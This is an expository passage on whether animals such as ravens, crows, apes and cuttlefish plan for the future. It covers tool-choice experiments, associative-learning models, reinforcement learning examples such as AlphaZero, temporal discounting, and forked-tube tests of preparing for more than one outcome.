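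Both the triangle and the square had worked before, but only the square would work again. Most children aged five to seven took the square. Four-year-olds were as likely to take the triangle as the square, even though they could remember which problem they had seen.

So an individual can pass an ordinary spoon test by preferring an object that has earned rewards before, as human children of about four seem to do. The 2025 review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* nevertheless describes the spoon test as requiring subjects to hold representations of different possible futures. A test in which only one of the objects has ever earned a reward doesn't require this.

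The children's results don't show that ravens also relied on association or that four-year-olds lack foresight. Seed suggests that young children may find it hard to act for the future without being distracted by things that are valuable now. A child might know that the triangle machine has gone and still reach for a triangle because triangles have been valuable before. That would be a failure of self-control more than of foresight. Success with two valuable objects is therefore much more informative than failure.

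### Crows that had to change tools

Boeckle and eight colleagues applied the same principle to birds in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020). The group included Clayton, who had done much of the work on planning in jays, and Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study. They preregistered the experiment, committing to a method before they had results.

Inherited habits are a more obvious concern with New Caledonian crows than with ravens, because the crows use tools in the wild, but the experimenters mostly taught them new uses. Nobody has seen wild New Caledonian crows use stones as tools. Some wild populations make hooks, but the population these crows came from does not, and in the experiment the crows used a hook only by dropping it into a feeding machine.

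The crows learned to get food in three ways. They could push or pull it out of a horizontal tube with a stick, drop a stone on a platform that collapsed and released it, or put the hook into the machine's slot. Each tool had earned the crows food but worked with only one apparatus.

Next, the crows had to learn how a trial went, using only the tube. A crow looked at the baited tube for a minute, then moved to a compartment where it couldn't see the tube. Five minutes later it could choose one of five things: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a piece of food. After another ten minutes, the door opened and the crow could take its choice to the tube. In some trials the tube contained meat, which crows love, and the tray held a tiny piece of apple, which they like less, so the best choice was the stick. In others the meat was on the tray and the apple in the tube, so the best choice was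 to take the meat and ignore the tube.

Nine crows began the training. Three never reached the required standard with the tools, and two more failed to make the right choices with the tube. The remaining four took 20 to 25 trials to learn. Fewer than half of the crows got far enough to display the skill, so it can hardly be attributed to the species in general, though some may have failed for reasons unrelated to planning for the future, such as trouble with the tools.

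In the test, each crow had ten trials, in which it saw the platform and the feeding machine alternately instead of the tube. The right choice therefore alternated between the stone and the hook. The crows had never had to choose a tool in advance for either apparatus. If they had simply chosen the object that had worked best recently, they would have taken the stick, which was now always wrong.

| Crow | Correct in training with the tube | Correct in the test |
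|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 17 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Triton | 18 of 21 | 7 of 10 |
| Uranus | 19 of 25 | 7 of 10 |
| Saturn | 19 of 23 | 3 of 10 |

The crows showed no sign of improving over the ten trials, so the three that succeeded probably weren't learning the answers as they went.

### How likely is seven out of ten?

If a crow has the same probability *p* of being right on every trial, the probability that it gets exactly *k* right out of ten is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* trials from ten. A crow choosing at random among five things has *p* = 0.2, so its probability of getting seven or more right is about 0.0009, the sum of the results for *k* = 7, 8, 9 and 10.

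That figure makes the crows' result look slightly more impressive than it is, because they never took the ball or the apple and may have learned during training to ignore them. If so, they were choosing among only three tools. With *p* at one in three, the probability of seven or more rises to about 0.02. That is still low for one crow, and the probability that at least three of four crows would do it by chance is only about 0.00003. Boeckle and colleagues made the same adjustment, and three of the four crows still did significantly better than chance.

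A crow could also have a favourite tool. If it always took the stone, it would be right whenever it had seen the platform and wrong whenever it had seen the machine, and would score five out of ten. The researchers treated five as significantly above chance, so such a crow would have passed without paying attention to what it had seen. However, no crow scored five, and a score of seven requires at least two correct choices for each apparatus.

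The least favourable assumption for the crows is that they also ignored the stick and guessed between the stone and the hook. Such a crow would score seven or more about 17 percent of the time, so Triton's and Uranus's results would not be remarkable individually. Neptune's nine would still be unusual, at about 1 percent, and the chance of three of the four crows scoring seven or more would be about 2 percent. But it is hard to see why a crow that took no notice of the apparatus would avoid the stick, which had brought it so much food in training.

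Saturn's score is puzzling, since he had learned the tube routine as well as the others had. He had also done best in an earlier experiment on metatool problems, in which an animal has to use one tool to get another. Gruber and colleagues (2019) report in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* that Saturn was right in all 20 of his trials and Triton in 16 of hers. Vonk (2019), in *Sticks and stones*, argues that an associative explanation makes it doubtful how far those results reflect any representation of future states. Whatever explains them, a crow that can work through several steps to get food now may still fail to choose a tool for later.

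### What the crows might have learned

The crow experiment answers the main objection to the raven study. The same crow takes a stone after seeing one apparatus and a hook after seeing another, which a general liking for an object that has led to food can't explain. The crow must use its memory of what it saw five minutes earlier.

The crow might choose the stone without expecting to see the apparatus again. In training the platform had always gone with the stone, so seeing the platform could bring the stone to mind and make it attractive for a while. Boeckle and colleagues admit that they can't completely rule out some kind of associative learning, though they think it unlikely because the crows had learned the routine with a different apparatus and because there were delays before the choice and before the reward. The delays do make the simplest kinds of learning less plausible. But the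 crow only needs to remember the platform for five minutes, and it has already made its choice by the time it gets the food.

Boeckle and colleagues suggest the control that would help most, which is to show the crow the apparatus and then remove or destroy it while the crow watches. A crow that is planning should then give up on the tool and take the apple, while a crow that has merely been reminded of the tool should still want the tool. They also suggest using different low-value foods in training and the test, or including trials in which the ball is the best choice, to make sure that the crows haven't just learned to ignore everything except tools.

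Destroying the apparatus would work better than removing it. Kabadayi and Osvath took the box away in front of their ravens and later brought it back, so a bird that still chooses the tool after a removal may reasonably expect the box to return. The crows would first need to learn, on a different apparatus, that a broken one gives no food.

An even stricter version would show the crow both the platform and the feeding machine, then break one of them. Seeing both would remind the crow of the stone and the hook, and it would have been rewarded for using each before. If the experimenters varied which apparatus the crow saw last and which one they broke, only a crow that took account of which apparatus it could still use would keep choosing the right tool.

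## Whether learning from reward can explain the results

Critics of the ape and raven studies argued that the animals had simply come to like the right object. To find out how much such a liking could explain, Johan Lind, an ethologist at Stockholm University, expressed the idea in equations and ran simulated animals through two of the studies, Mulcahy and Call's with apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's with ravens. The simulated animals couldn't imagine the future or work out what an action would lead to, but they usually chose the right object.

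### How a tool becomes attractive

The equations come from an earlier paper, *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, by Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016). A simulated animal stores two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the value of responding in a particular way to something it sees, such as taking a tool. The other, *w*, is the learned value of seeing that thing. Some things, such as food, also have an inborn value, *u*, which experience doesn't change.

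Suppose the animal sees S, does B, and then comes to something new. If *u*′ and *w*′ are the inborn and learned values of the new thing, the stored numbers change as follows:

Δ*v* = α_v (*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α_w (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

The learning rates α_v and α_w are between 0 and 1, so each update moves a number part of the way towards the value of whatever came next. Once the number matches that value, the term in brackets is zero and learning stops.

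Without *w*′, an action could gain value only if food followed it immediately, so taking a tool to use later would never become worthwhile. Including it allows for conditioned reinforcement, in which a stimulus with no inborn value can reward the action that led to it because the stimulus has preceded reward. Dog trainers rely on this when they sound a clicker before giving food. After enough repetitions, a dog will learn a new trick just to hear the click.

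The animal chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*v*), where *v* is the action's value. If β is 0, it chooses at random. If β is large, it nearly always takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose an animal takes a tool, comes to an apparatus, uses the tool and gets food worth 10. All learned values start at 0, both learning rates are 0.5, and β is 1. On each trial, the trainer leads the animal through the whole sequence, and the value of taking the tool changes before the value of the apparatus does.

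| After trial | Learned value of the apparatus | Value of taking the tool | Chance of picking the tool over three worthless distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5 | 98% |

On the first trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus whose value is still 0, so the value of taking the tool stays at 0. The apparatus then leads to food, and its value rises to 5. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus with a value of 5, so the value of taking the tool rises halfway from 0 to 5, to 2.5. The tool now has a weight of exp(2.5), or about 12.2, and each of the three distractors has a weight of exp(0), or 1, so the chance of picking the tool is 12.2 out of 15.2, or 80 percent.

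An animal given a planning test straight after this training would almost certainly pass on the first trial without representing any future event. It would choose the tool only because it had learned to attach a high value to taking it, and that value would be just as high if someone had thrown the apparatus away an hour earlier. A longer wait before using the tool wouldn't make the animal less likely to choose it, because these values are long-term memories. As Lind remarks, a raven that has learned to give tokens to a person doesn't forget how by the next day.

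Animals do learn this way, and an experiment that Patricia Cronin published in 1980 shows that it can mislead them. Pigeons could peck a red light or a green one, and only red led to food, about a minute later. For one group, pecking red turned on a yellow light, then a blue one, and then the food arrived. Pecking green turned on blue, then yellow, and no food followed. These pigeons pecked green about 90 percent of the time, although a pigeon that knew where each peck led would have pecked red. According to Enquist and colleagues, blue had become rewarding because it often came just before food, and pecking green made blue appear at once.

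### Simulated apes and ravens

Lind set the value of the main food at 6 and that of the less attractive food at 2, with learning rates of 0.2 and β at 1. He simulated 500 animals in each case and took them through the real animals' training and tests in the original order. His results are more impressive because he kept the same settings throughout, rather than adjusting them to each experiment as Brea and colleagues did with their simulated jays.

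The simulations reproduced several features of the real results. In both, the apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse in the third, when they had to switch from a pipe to a hook. The ravens did well at first, less well when they could take a piece of food instead of waiting, and almost perfectly when they could use the stone or bottle cap soon after choosing it. The ravens did better overall than the apes.

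Lind attributes the difference between the species to their training. He thinks the ravens had more of it and could also learn beforehand that the distractors were useless. This explanation works well for the bottle cap, which the ravens had traded for food 35 times, but less well for the stone. By Lind's count, the ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone, while the apes had at least eleven with the pipe. He also had to guess how much the ravens had learned about the distractors, because the original paper didn't give enough detail. His simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones did. He suggests that the real birds benefited from their long experience with people and objects, which is plausible but isn't part of the model.

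When Lind removed *w* from the equations, the simulated animals never came to prefer the useful object, and they took the small piece of food more and more often. So the simplest kind of associative learning can't explain these studies, and a critic who attributes the results to learning has to include conditioned reinforcement.

The simulation was least accurate for the apes' last experiment, in which they got the reward for bringing back the hook without having to use it. Lind counts 2 successes in 16 trials for the real apes, a lower rate than in the simulation. He notes that a larger penalty for each action would narrow the gap, but many failed predictions could be improved by adjusting the model after seeing the result. He also considers the experiment hard to interpret, and he is probably right, since the link between bringing the hook and getting the reward was much less clear to the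 apes than in the earlier tests.

The simulation also underestimated how often the ravens would take food immediately instead of waiting to trade the bottle cap. When the wait was 15 minutes, the real ravens took the food in about a quarter of trials, while the simulated ravens almost never did. Lind counts this as a success because both preferred the cap, but the rates weren't very close.

Even so, Lind offers an explanation of why the real ravens took the food less often when the wait was short. Kabadayi had argued that they were allowing for the delay. Lind points out that the delay also changed how often taking the object was rewarded. When there was a wait, a raven got nothing for taking the stone from the tray, then got food when it picked the stone up again 15 minutes later. Only every second choice was therefore rewarded, compared with every choice when the box was available right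 away.

A rough calculation with Lind's settings shows that how often taking the stone is rewarded could matter a great deal. If it is rewarded only every second time, its value settles at about 3.3 just before each choice from the tray, compared with 6 if it is always rewarded. When the tray also holds food worth 2 and three distractors worth nothing, the chance of taking the stone is about 73 percent in the first case and 98 percent in the second. The real ravens took it in 73.8 percent of trials at first and later in all of them. The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out the small penalty that Lind gave each action and assumes that the ravens already knew exactly how good the food was.

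But the stone's value could rise from 3.3 towards 6 only after several quick rewards. If the ravens were learning this way, they should still have taken the food occasionally at the start of the last experiment, but they never did. This slightly favours Kabadayi's explanation, although the ravens had just seen the box, which complicates the interpretation.

Lind did not simulate the Osvaths' study, in which apes saved a hose for sucking up fruit soup. Its results would have been harder to reproduce with his model because each ape had only one training trial. With Lind's settings and values starting at 0, one trial would raise the value of taking the hose to 0.24 at most, and an ape would pick it over three distractors only about 30 percent of the time. The real apes chose it almost every time. A modeler could assume that apes learn faster, or that they already knew something about hoses.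 But the apes also picked unfamiliar objects that would work as straws, so the model would need another rule for how value spreads between similar objects. Such rules exist, but the result would depend heavily on what the ape treats as similar. An ape that treats a garden hose and a stiff plastic pipe as alike because both are hollow already knows something about how the tool works.

The model doesn't cover caching either. Lind excludes the jays because storing and eating food involve different motivations, and his model keeps the animals' motivation for food constant.

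Lind concluded that "one cannot rule out" that associative learning completely accounts for the results of the two studies. His simulations could not support a stronger conclusion because he compared a fuller learning model with a simpler one, but neither with a simulated animal that planned. A Stockholm University press release overstated the finding by announcing that the study "rejects" the idea that ravens and great apes plan as humans do.

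The simulations do show that the tests were too easy to pass. Osvath and Kabadayi had defined flexible planning as deciding about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in domains for which it has no predisposition. Lind replied that his model meets this definition, because a simulated raven, with neither the box nor the food in sight, takes a stone that will get it food later. He is right, but the simulated raven represents nothing about the future, so it is making only a future-directed choice.

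### When the right tool keeps changing

Lind published his paper two years before the experiment in which New Caledonian crows had to alternate between two tools. His model does not predict the results of that experiment if the crows responded only to the tray in front of them. By the time of the test, they had earned a lot of food with the stick, so it should have had the highest value in the model.

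For example, suppose taking the stick is worth 6 and taking the stone or the hook is worth 4. With β at 1, a crow would take the stick about 79 percent of the time and each of the other two about 11 percent. The stick never worked in the test, so its value would gradually fall, but that wouldn't teach the crow when to take the stone and when to take the hook. Each worked on half the trials, so their values would stay about equal, and a crow that had given up on the stick would still be right only about half the time. Three of the four real crows did better than that.

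One could rescue the model by making the value of each choice depend on which apparatus the crow saw earlier. The crow would store one value for taking the stone from the tray after seeing the platform and another for taking it after seeing the feeding machine. Enquist and colleagues had already suggested something similar, giving a value to a sequence of two stimuli instead of just the latest one. The crow would then take the stone after the platform and the hook after the machine without needing to represent the future.

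This addition requires two further assumptions. The first is that the crow remembers the apparatus for five minutes. Associative theorists have themselves collected much of the evidence that animals remember poorly over such delays. In one common test, an animal sees something for a few seconds and later has to pick it out from two options. According to *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, animals of many species do this almost perfectly when there is no delay but much worse after even a short one, while people can do it without error after 48 hours. Clark's nutcrackers remember for months where they have hidden seeds, but they can't remember the colour of a light for much more than a minute. A box with meat in it is presumably more memorable to a crow than a coloured light is to a nutcracker, so five minutes may not be too long. Still, a theorist who uses animals' poor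 memories to argue against planning can't also assume good memories whenever the learning model requires them.

The second assumption is that remembering the platform works the same way as seeing it. According to *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, the crows had practised the waiting routine only with the tube, so they began the test with no stored value for taking a stone five minutes after seeing the platform. The value must have carried over from training in which the apparatus was more immediately connected to the tool.

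This explanation is still lean in the sense that it doesn't involve foresight, but it is no longer simple. Enquist and colleagues point out that an animal that can distinguish *n* stimuli has *n*² possible pairs to learn about, so 20 stimuli would give 400 pairs, and the animal would meet each pair less often than a single stimulus. To learn at a reasonable speed, it would have to ignore most pairs or generalise well from one to another.

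The explanation also becomes harder to test, because if researchers can count anything the animal remembers as something it responds to, they can explain almost any correct choice afterwards. In *Simple minds*, Heyes warns against both "association-blindness", the failure to consider associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour, and "simple-mindedness", the assumption that associative explanations are automatically better than more cognitive ones. The enriched model deserves to be taken seriously as a rival to planning, but it shouldn't be preferred just because it is called associative.

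A better test would be to see what a crow does after learning that a familiar choice now has a different consequence. Even the enriched model predicts that the crow would adjust only after making the choice again and experiencing the result.

### Stored values and worked-out consequences

Researchers who study learning call a choice "model-based" when the animal uses its knowledge of what follows what (the "model") to work out where its actions would lead. They call a choice "model-free" when the animal relies on stored values for its actions instead. Lind's simulated animals are model-free because they remember how good it has been to take a tool but not what taking it leads to.

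A model-based animal stores the steps separately. It knows that taking the tool leads to the apparatus and that using it there leads to food, and it combines these facts with how much it wants the food. In general, it works out the value of an action B in a situation S like this:

value of B in S = sum over possible next situations S′ of P(S′ | S, B) × (*u*′ + value of the best action in S′)

P(S′ | S, B) is the probability that B leads from S to S′. In the example with the tool, every step is certain and only the food has inborn value, so the animal calculates a value of 10. If the food becomes worthless, the animal gets 0 the next time it does the calculation.

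*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) illustrates a related distinction with driving. A learner plans each manoeuvre with its result in mind, but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. Psychologists call the first action goal-directed and the second habitual, and many equate these with model-based and model-free choice.

Anthony Dickinson, who later worked with Clayton on jays, helped develop the outcome-devaluation test to tell them apart. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual version. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets, and some get much more practice than others. The experimenters then make the pellets undesirable to half the rats by letting them eat their fill or teaching them an aversion to the food. The other rats go through the same procedure with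 a different food. Finally, all the rats can press the lever again, but no food comes out.

After moderate training, the rats that no longer want the pellets press the lever less than the others. After extensive training, they press it about as much as the others, as if they no longer consider what the lever is for.

Researchers have to run the final test without food because otherwise even a model-free animal could learn during the test that pressing is no longer worthwhile. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that model-free learners do adjust after devaluation, but more slowly, and questions whether model-free choice and habit should be equated.

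The earlier example shows how slow the adjustment can be. After three training trials, taking the tool is worth 5 and the apparatus is worth 8.75. Suppose the food now becomes worthless, and the animal goes through the sequence three more times. The value of taking the tool first rises to 6.9, because the apparatus still has its old value when the animal reaches it. It then falls to 5.6 and 3.9. After these three trials, the animal would still pick the tool over three worthless distractors 94 percent of the time. A model-based animal that knew the food was worthless would have no reason to pick the tool.

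The rats that press less after moderate training are hard to explain if animals have only stored values, because these rats have never pressed the lever and received food they didn't want. They must be combining what they know about the lever with what they have since learned about the food. In a limited sense they are planning, because they choose whether to press based on what pressing would bring. This is still very different from preparing for tomorrow, since the lever is right in front of them and the food used to come quickly. But if a rat can do this, it seems strange to assume that a raven choosing a stone relies only on a stored value.

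Rats can also act out of habit, so showing that a species can make model-based choices doesn't show how an individual made a particular choice. The ravens' long practice with the bottle cap might have encouraged a habit, but nobody knows how much practice a raven would need, and the amount is hard to predict even in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which repetition failed to make people's behavior more habitual.

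Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, as in devaluation studies, so that they can't learn during the test. Experimenters could combine devaluation with a test of whether animals save tools. Suppose that ravens learned to get one food with a stone and another with a bottle cap, and liked the two foods equally. In a different room, the experimenters could let them find out that the food they got with the stone had turned bitter. They would then offer both objects on one tray, an hour before either could be used. Ravens that relied on the value they had already learned for each object would take the stone as readily as the cap, while ravens that considered what each object would get them should prefer the cap on their first trial.

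The experimenters would need to check that the ravens no longer wanted the bitter food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if devaluation is too weak, researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A raven that still quite liked the food would have a good reason to keep taking the stone to get it.

A preference for the cap could also have a simpler explanation than planning. The stone might remind the raven of the bitter food, so that the raven avoids the stone without thinking about using it. Even so, the raven would have to connect the stone with a particular food, which Lind's simulated ravens cannot do.

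### Programs that play games

Lind thinks researchers underestimate associative learning in animals, and he uses artificial intelligence to show what such learning can do. Programs that learn from reward have reached human level at video games and beaten the best players at Go and chess. He finds it paradoxical that computer scientists credit this kind of learning with complex, human-like behaviour while animal cognition researchers dismiss it as too crude to explain ravens' behaviour.

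The equations in Lind's model closely resemble methods that computer scientists use, and Enquist and colleagues show that, with enough experience, this kind of learning can produce close to the best possible behaviour in many situations. But it can take a very long time. Enquist and colleagues estimate that an animal will need about 10,000 attempts to find a sequence of four actions by trial and error if it has ten to choose from at each step and must start again after any mistake. The animals in planning studies avoided this problem because experimenters first taught them to use the tool at the apparatus, where the reward came immediately.

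His chess example, AlphaZero, supports his case less well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate of the game's result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. So far this resembles Lind's model, in which past rewards determine how good a situation seems.

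However, AlphaZero searches ahead rather than simply playing the move its network rates highest. It uses the rules to work out what position each move would lead to, considers possible replies, and continues along the most promising lines. It then chooses a move based on how often it explored each option. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, what the network has learned limits both how many moves the program considers and how far ahead it has to look. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

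AlphaZero's learning also depends on its search. After each game, the program adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result, *v*, with the real one, *z*. The second is smaller when the network's move probabilities, **p**, are closer to those the search produced, **π**, so the network learns from looking ahead as well as from winning and losing. The last penalizes large values in the network's settings, θ.

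AlphaZero is therefore model-based when it plays. If anything, its success suggests that learned values work especially well when combined with planning, not that stored values alone are enough for chess. Lind and his colleagues came closer to acknowledging this in a later paper, *Social learning through associative processes*, where they wrote that such programs combine associative learning with "sophisticated perceptual processing and other algorithmic elements". In AlphaZero, one of those elements is an explicit search through future moves.

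The video-game program is a better example for Lind because it chose its actions using learned values, without searching ahead. It shows that such values can produce skilful behaviour in a complicated setting, although the program had far more practice than any raven in a planning study.

A system can learn to plan by being rewarded, which complicates the question further. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers hadn't given it a search procedure, and its training method counts as model-free. Bush and colleagues still found plans represented inside the program, and altering those plans changed its behaviour.

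So even if ravens save bottle caps only because of reward, they might have learned to value the caps, or they might have learned what the caps are for and worked out that saving them would be useful.

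## How long animals wait and how many outcomes they prepare for

An animal that can plan may still plan badly. It may know how it could use a tool in an hour but choose a grape it can eat now, because an hour is too long to wait. It may also prepare for one possible outcome and ignore another that is just as likely.

### What a delay costs

People and other animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists call this temporal discounting. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, report that animals' choices tend to fit a hyperbolic curve:

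V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the animal now. The number k measures how impatient the animal is.

Suppose an animal can have one item of food now or three items after 60 seconds. If k is 0.1 per second, the three items are worth 3/(1 + 6), or 0.43 of an immediate item, so the animal takes the one item now. If k is 0.02, they are worth 3/(1 + 1.2), or 1.36 immediate items, so it waits. An animal with a k of 0.1 would wait up to 20 seconds for three items, and an animal with a k of 0.02 would wait up to 100 seconds.

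A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an animal's preference can reverse as the rewards get closer. If both rewards are moved a minute further away, the impatient animal values one item after 60 seconds at 0.14 and three items after 120 seconds at 0.23, so it prefers the three. A minute later, when the single item is available immediately, it takes the one. An exponential curve removes the same proportion of the value every second, so an extra minute reduces the value of both rewards by the same factor and the preference never reverses.

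When experimenters put food on the tray in a tool test, the animal has to choose when the immediate food is most tempting. An ape that takes a grape instead of the tool may still have foreseen the later reward.

The formula also makes it hard to explain why some apes passed such tests. Even with k at 0.02, a reward 70 minutes (4,200 seconds) away keeps only 1/85 of its value, because 1 + 0.02 × 4,200 is 85. The fruit soup in the Osvaths' study would have had to be worth more than 85 grapes for an ape to choose the hose over one grape, yet the apes often chose the hose. Perhaps the wait bothered them little, since they spent it with their group rather than staring at food they had to leave alone. Or perhaps they weren't weighing the soup against the grape, and had come to like the hose itself.

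### Ten minutes for a crow, two for a cuttlefish

Researchers measure patience in several ways. In an exchange task, the animal holds a piece of food and gets something better if it hands the piece back uneaten after a delay. In an accumulation task, food piles up within reach until the animal starts to eat, which ends the trial. In an intertemporal choice task, the animal chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later, and after choosing it doesn't have to keep resisting the small one.

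Except for the cuttlefish, the figures below come from Miller and colleagues.

| Animal | Task | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| African grey parrot | exchange for better food | 15 minutes |
| Carrion crow | exchange for better food | 10 minutes |
| Common raven | accumulation | 320 seconds between items, or 640 when waiting brought better food |
| Chimpanzee | accumulation | 17 seconds between items, for 36 items |
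| Rhesus macaque | accumulation of better food | 120 seconds between items |
| Common cuttlefish | waiting for better prey | 50 to 130 seconds, depending on the individual |

We can't rank the species by these figures. The raven's 320 seconds is almost twenty times the chimpanzee's 17, but a chimpanzee that waits 17 seconds for each of 36 items waits about ten minutes in all. The parrot had learned to obey the command "wait" and heard it during the test, while other grey parrots waited only a few seconds. A maximum also reflects only the most patient individual, often in only a few trials.

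Animals' willingness to wait also depends on the kind of reward. With a two-second delay, crows were almost 15 times as likely to exchange food for something better as for more of the same, and Goffin's cockatoos were five times as likely. Miller and colleagues suggest that corvids may prefer a smaller amount because it is easier to carry and hide. The chimpanzees in their comparison were offered only more food for waiting, and they did better than the birds. In direct comparisons among primates, great apes have generally waited longer than monkeys.

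Patience may not be a single ability. Miller and colleagues found no reliable link between how well individual crows and ravens did in the exchange task and how well they did in the accumulation task. Capuchin monkeys waited considerably longer when they only had to choose the delayed reward than when they had to keep resisting food within reach.

In an experiment that Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues published in 2021, six cuttlefish could eat a piece of prawn straight away or wait for a live shrimp, which they preferred. All six waited when the shrimp was going to become available, but not when they had learned that its compartment would stay shut, so they were not simply slow to eat. Because cuttlefish are molluscs, only very distantly related to apes and crows, the ability to hold out for better food has probably evolved more than once.

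### Patience without a plan

A cuttlefish that waits two minutes for a shrimp instead of eating a prawn immediately is not necessarily planning. It can see the shrimp and already wants it, so it only has to resist the prawn. It may have learned that waiting gets it better food, much as a predator learns to stalk. Because the animal is hungry throughout, most tests of patience also can't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that animals cannot plan for a need they don't currently feel.

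Impatience is equally poor evidence that an animal lacks foresight, because while the animal waits, a rival may take the food, a predator may arrive, or a chance to feed elsewhere may pass. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in each second that a rival will take the three items. After a minute, they will still be there about 30 percent of the time, so they are worth 0.89 of an item on average. An animal that understood this risk should take the one item now. If the risk were 1 percent per second, the three items would be worth 1.64, and it should wait. Human children also wait less in places where adults have proved unreliable.

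Different ways of life may favour different amounts of patience. Jeffrey Stevens and his colleagues found that common marmosets wait longer for a larger portion of food than cotton-top tamarins do. Marmosets gnaw holes in trees and feed on the gum that slowly seeps out, but tamarins eat more insects, which escape if a monkey hesitates. Tamarins were more willing than marmosets to travel farther for a larger portion. Cuttlefish may be patient because they spend much of their lives sitting still in camouflage and risk being eaten whenever they move. These explanations are plausible, but researchers usually think of them after seeing the results, and many other differences between the two monkey species could be responsible.

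An animal can also fail to plan when patience isn't the problem. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight*, describe two dolphins at Disney World that learned to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside to get a reward. A door shut about 15 seconds after the weight went in. When the researchers put the stick more than 80 feet away, fetching it first would have taken no longer, but the dolphins still dropped the weight first and returned with the stick too late. They eventually gave up.

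Measuring patience and foresight in the same animals would help researchers tell impatience from a lack of foresight. An ape that chooses a grape over a tool and also refuses to wait a minute for three grapes may just be impatient. If it waits for the three grapes but still chooses a grape over the tool, it more likely didn't understand what the tool was for.

### A tube with two exits

Before most tests of planning, experimenters teach the animal what will happen. Seed and Dickerson point out in *Future thinking* that this removes the uncertainty involved in real preparation. A traveller, for example, may pack both a raincoat and sunglasses because either could be useful.

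In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a simple test of whether children and apes prepare for more than one outcome. An experimenter drops a reward into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The reward may fall from either exit at the bottom, so the subject can be sure of catching it only by putting a hand under each. The test needs hardly any instructions. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* adds that each outcome is equally likely and that covering the second exit takes almost no effort, so a subject has no good reason to ignore one of them.

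Two-year-olds rarely covered both exits on the first trial. Some started covering both after several attempts, but some of those later went back to covering one. Success rose steadily with age, and four-year-olds typically covered both from the start and kept doing so. In later studies, most children became able to do this consistently between the ages of three and five.

The apes behaved much like the two-year-olds. None of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans covered both exits on the first trial, according to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025). Two chimpanzees and one orangutan did so at least once later. The most successful chimpanzee covered both in 34 of 84 trials, including 13 in a row, but then went back to using one hand.

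Redshaw and Suddendorf attach great importance to these relapses, because an ape that had realised that two hands guarantee the reward would have no reason to go back to using one. They suggest that apes and two-year-olds may be unable to consider that their own prediction could be wrong.

Even if they are right, the result doesn't show that apes can't plan. An ape that puts its hand under the left exit because it expects a grape there is acting on a representation of the future, though it may represent only one possible future at a time.

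### Why a capable animal might fail

Covering both exits could be awkward for an ape. Lambert and Osvath tested this with two parallel tubes in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018). When two rewards were certain to fall, one from each tube, the chimpanzees covered both exits in only 24.4 percent of trials, so something other than uncertainty evidently made the action difficult or unattractive. When a single reward could fall from either tube, they covered both even less often, in 3.4 percent of trials.

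Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, emphasize that sevenfold difference. They also note that three of the chimpanzees learned to cover both exits almost every time when two rewards fell, but then did so in only 17 to 58 percent of trials when a single reward could fall from either tube. Clumsiness can't explain the lower rate. But two rewards may be a stronger prompt to use both hands than one reward is, so the difference doesn't have to come from a failure to imagine alternatives.

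Three-year-old children show a similar pattern. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) found that they tended to cover both exits when something was certain to come out of each, but only one when they couldn't tell which exit it would use. The same study found no evidence that spider monkeys, capuchins or baboons could prepare for two possibilities.

The subject also has to understand how tubes work. Seed and Dickerson cite experiments in which young children and chimpanzees expected food dropped into a slanted or S-shaped tube to land straight below, even though the tube had only one exit. An animal that doesn't understand a bent tube can't know that a forked one has two possible results. Redshaw and Suddendorf's subjects didn't put their hands directly below the opening, so they weren't making exactly this mistake, but they may still have understood tubes poorly.

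Children can also think about an alternative without preparing for it. In an earlier experiment by Sarah Beck and her colleagues, a toy mouse could come down either branch of a forked slide, and children could lay out mats to catch it. Only a minority of three- to five-year-olds put down two mats, yet they could say where the mouse would have ended up if it had gone the other way. In another study, three-year-olds who first watched someone demonstrate how to cover one exit and how to cover both did about as well with the forked tube as four-year-olds.

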